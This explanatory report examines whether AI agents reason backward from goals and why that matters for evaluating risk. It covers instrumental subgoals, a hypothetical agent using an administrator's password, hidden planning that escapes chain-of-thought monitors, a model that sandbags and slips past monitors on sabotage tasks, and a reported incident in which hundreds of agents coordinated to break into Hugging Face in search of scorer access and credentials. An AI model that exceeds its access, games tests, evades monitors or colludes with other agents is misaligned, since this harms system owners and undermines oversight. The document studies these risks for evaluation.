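Moalla and colleagues' loop settled eight of 236 problems marked as open in a public collection. The eight included variants of two Erdős problems and the existence of a particular quantum state. The loop did not prescribe a direction of reasoning, so any backward reasoning came from the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The published theorems and Lean proofs establish the results, but they don't show whether the model reached its main ideas by working backward from the goal or forward from known facts.

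Formal proofs can be especially misleading about how a proof was discovered when they are written after the discovery. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that takes a mathematics paper and the theorems to prove, and writes a complete formal version, which for one paper was 8,513 lines long. The lemmas and their order may follow the paper, and mathematicians often rearrange an argument for presentation after they have found it.

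The largest efforts may have no single direction. Moalla and colleagues report that OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 agents that exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Some agents could have worked backward from the theorem while others worked forward from known results.

To establish the direction of reasoning, researchers would need the failed attempts, the order in which lemmas appeared and the reasoning that led to them. Companies usually withhold the full reasoning of their strongest models. *Eureka*'s developers make their recorded benchmark runs available on request, and their system uses an open-weight model. Researchers could therefore study the system's abandoned lemmas and intervene on the model's activations, which they can't do with a model available only through a company's interface.

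## Goal-directed agents and the evaluation of risk

Evaluators of AI risk care whether a system can reason from a goal to what the goal requires. The main reason is that an agent that can run programs, send messages or spend money may find subgoals that involve changing something in the world, whereas a theorem prover working back from its goal finds only more statements to prove.

### From a harmless goal to harmful means

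The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system represents a goal and knows what its possible actions require and change.
2. Such a system can derive subgoals that nobody trained it to pursue.
3. Some of these subgoals, such as money, computing power or access to accounts, serve many different goals.
4. Some ways of achieving them harm people.
5. Therefore, a system with a harmless goal may adopt harmful means.

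The third premise comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. His example is a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off unless its designers took precautions, since it can't win games while it is off. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) calls such aims convergent instrumental subgoals and describes them as a key part of many accounts of how AI could become dangerous.

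Goal regression shows how the harmful step can arise. Suppose an office agent has to finish a data analysis by Friday and doesn't have enough computing time, so getting more becomes a subgoal. The agent could ask the administrator and wait for a reply. It could also log in with the administrator's password, which is in a file the agent can already read. The regression formula allows both actions without marking the second as wrong, and the second leaves less to do.

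### Where the argument can fail

The second premise requires the system to search back from its goal. A network can take only a limited number of steps in a single pass, but the password is only two steps from the finished analysis. Money and access are useful for so many goals partly because they are usually only a few steps away, so a limit on depth rules out elaborate schemes more than simple ones. An agent that writes out its reasoning can search much further than a single pass allows.

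A language model may not need to search to find that money and passwords are useful. Its training data includes many texts in which people use them to get things done, so it may recall their usefulness instead. That would make the premise that "nobody trained it" less accurate, but it wouldn't make the agent any safer.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises if constraints reliably rule out the harmful means. A designer can add "nobody has misused the password" to the goal, and regression then rejects the login because logging in would undo part of the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles work this way, such as the principle that it is good to make money but not by fraud. However, the designer has to anticipate each harmful means, and a rule about the administrator's password doesn't cover a colleague's. In a language model, a constraint is also usually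 a learned tendency that other tendencies can outweigh.

A system can also reach the same steps without reasoning backward. An agent that explores its files might come across the password, notice how much it makes possible and use it. Or reinforcement learning might have rewarded collecting passwords so often that the agent does it out of habit. An agent may therefore be unsafe even if evaluators find no backward chaining in it.

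### Whether models use the abilities they have

The argument also assumes that a system puts its abilities to work for its goal. Everitt and colleagues tested this assumption. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R*_model − *R*_random) / (*R*_full − *R*_random),

where *R*_model is the model's average score on a task, *R*_random is the score from random actions, and *R*_full is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices produce towers 15 cm tall on average, full use of the model's abilities would produce 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by doing its best.

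Estimating *R*_full is the difficult part, and the researchers did it by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower using two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure as often as it likes. For an 8 cm block, averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

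The researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors of the recorded size to the true block heights, selected the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's true height. The average tower height shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the tower task as when measuring was its only task.

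In one of the three other tasks, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions were replaced with random ones and a fifth of the status updates included an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt. The third combined building with measuring.

Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built poor towers without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be.

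The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Longer contexts didn't explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

The models nearly always recognised that they had to measure the blocks before stacking them, but they put too little effort into this subgoal. Deriving a subgoal and pursuing it are therefore separate abilities, and the argument about harmful means depends on both. The experiment doesn't show how the models identified the subgoal. They could have worked back from the tower to the heights they needed, or followed a familiar procedure of measuring before building.

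A low score can also result from how a model was trained. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. The results are also a poor guide to current agents because the tested models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

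### A needed key and a useless one

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the behaviour and activations of one agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent receives a text map of a square grid with walls, reasons in writing, and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids range in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

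The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. The result of the swap is weak evidence about the direction of planning, because in randomly generated grids neither end should be harder to search from on average.

The experiments with keys are more informative. In one type of grid, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the agent has to fetch a key first. In another, there is a key but no door, so the key is useless. In a third, two equally short paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them. The prompt explains what keys and doors do.

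| Grid | Reached the goal (%) | Picked up the key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Key but no door | 98.9 | 17.0 |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5 | – |

The agent's results in the first row could come from a perfect backward reasoner, which works out that the goal requires an open door and the door requires a key, or from an agent that simply tends to pick up keys. The second row helps distinguish between these explanations. With no door, 97.2% of the agent's moves were still optimal, but 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

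The useless key is like H in the six-rule example, which backward chaining never reached. A forward search for the shortest path might examine the key's square, but the path it found would not include a detour to the key. The detours therefore suggest that something other than planning affects the agent's moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

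The agent ignored the useless key in 83% of runs, so habit can't be the whole explanation either. A further test could make a different object open the door, one that has no such associations. For example, the prompt could say that a spoon opens the door, and the grid could contain both a spoon and a key. An agent that works from what the door requires would fetch the spoon, and fetching the key first would suggest habit.

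### Reading the agent's map and plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to find out what the agent represents. One probe predicted what was on each square of the grid from activations recorded just before the agent began to reason. It was right for about 70% of squares, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. A simpler, linear probe did much worse. Accuracy fell from 75% before the agent reasoned to 60% afterward.

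The researchers used these maps to test whether the agent's mistakes were consistent with its apparent beliefs about the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That conclusion calls for caution because the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of all moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a mistaken move can also be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The share of mistakes that the map seemed to explain was indeed highest in grids with few walls.

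A second probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves at once from its activations. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% before the agent reasoned to 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, however, it was more accurate with the activations from before reasoning, predicting the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. Reasoning seems to shift what the activations encode from the whole route towards the next move.

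None of this shows whether the agent built its route from the start or from the goal. The measure counts a prediction of five moves as correct only if all five are right, so accuracy would fall as the sequence gets longer even if the agent had chosen the last moves first. Researchers could instead score each future move separately at several points in the agent's reasoning and see which end of the route becomes readable first, much as Bush and colleagues tracked how plans developed in the Sokoban agent.

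The causal evidence is also weak. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the agent's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at either the grid's tokens or the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is much like giving the agent a different grid to read. Editing a single layer at the kind of tokens where they had decoded the map had no effect. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the causal link open.

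### Plans that leave no text

How much a model can plan without writing its plan down matters for safety. If the office agent writes "I need more computing time, and the administrator's password would give me that", a person or a monitoring program can step in before the agent logs in. If the agent works this out in its activations and writes only "Logging in", they have much less to act on.

Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model depends on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when an ordinary model is asked to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. But a reasoning model learns to reason at length before it acts, so its text can be part of the computation that leads to the action. Even then, the text may omit something that affected the result.

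The few measurements of reasoning that models do not write out come from narrow tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 looked seven steps ahead in star graphs, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked forward through chains of arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen were motivated partly by the risk that a model might scheme without alerting a monitor, but they seldom found planning that reached far ahead.

Seven steps would be more than enough to get from the analysis to the password. But the prompt lists all of a star graph's edges, while an agent carrying out a task has to recall or discover what each action requires. Nobody has shown how far the star graph results apply to such agents.

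Another approach is to calculate how much unwritten reasoning a model's design would allow. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) and uses it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The measure does not show how much of this reasoning a model has learned to do. Xu and colleagues' small transformers had learned to do much less than their design permitted.

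The issue drew wide attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token. Ten layers run four times allow as many sequential steps as forty layers run once. A circuit like the tree model's, which climbs one edge per layer, could therefore take many more backward steps before the model produces its first word.

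The practical effect of this is disputed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays a statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that Astra's hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, says that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a bigger model could also do more of its work before writing.

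Tests of a finished model are more informative about its risks than its design is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

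OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This would make sense if Astra still has to write down long chains of reasoning. The findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. On OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules.

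### Success on long tasks

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these results with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that recent models such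 as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured as 10 hours might really be about 4 or 23 hours.

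An agent's horizon can grow without deeper planning. Suppose a task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If its success rate rises to 99.5%, that number doubles to about 138, even though the agent looks no further ahead. The 2025 study attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

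Time horizons still matter to the argument about harmful means because they indicate how long a course of action an agent could complete, whatever its purpose. They are less informative about open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful.

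### What agents gave as their reasons

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 took part in the attack.

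The investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning. They had AI models tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one tag allowed per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the test's automatic scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
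| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The first three reasons resemble the instrumental subgoals in the argument. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and information and access were means of doing so. Credentials are also useful for almost any goal. But METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. That is closer to exploring forward than to working back from a goal. An agent that follows another agent's assignment may not be doing either.

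Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This doesn't fit the simplest version of Omohundro's argument, in which a system protects itself because it can't otherwise achieve its goal. The behavior makes more sense if those agents had come to treat the group's success as a goal, or if they had learned in training to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

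The incident also shows how weak a learned constraint can be. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular actions for ethical reasons, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

These conclusions about motives are tentative. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They also had no mandate to study how the behaviour arose in training, so they couldn't tell whether the agents had derived these subgoals on the spot or had learned to pursue them earlier.

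### Whether outcome tests are enough

A sceptic could reply that evaluators should just test what agents do. A stolen password causes the same harm whether the agent worked back from its goal, found the file by chance or acted from habit. Outcome tests also avoid the disputes over labels and probes. In the experiments with keys, the agent's behaviour, not its activations, revealed its tendency to pursue keys.

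The sceptic is right that the direction of reasoning hardly affects how bad a given act is. But how an agent arrives at an act affects when the agent will repeat it and what would prevent that. Suppose two office agents, neither held back by a constraint, both steal the password, one because it plans from its goal and the other because it collects passwords out of habit. They would behave differently if the situation changed.

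| Situation | Agent that plans for its goal | Agent that acts from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing time, password in reach | takes it | takes it |
| Plenty of computing time, password in reach | leaves it | takes it |
| Too little computing time, password removed | looks for another way | carries on without it |

Allowing more computing time would stop the first agent but not the second, while removing the file would stop the second but might only redirect the first. An evaluator who tested only the first situation couldn't tell which remedy to use. All three tests measure outcomes, but an evaluator needs a hypothesis about the agent's reasoning to know that they are worth running. They distinguish planning from habit but not backward from forward planning, because an agent that searched forward for a way to finish its analysis would probably behave like the first one.

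Outcome tests also fail if the agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, if doing so served those goals. This concern is not purely theoretical, since Astra can underperform undetected when told to.

An evaluator also can't stage every situation that matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for investigations into how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators can't answer these questions solely from a record of what the agents did. They would also need the agents' reasoning, earlier versions of the model and the chance to rerun the agents under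 changed conditions.
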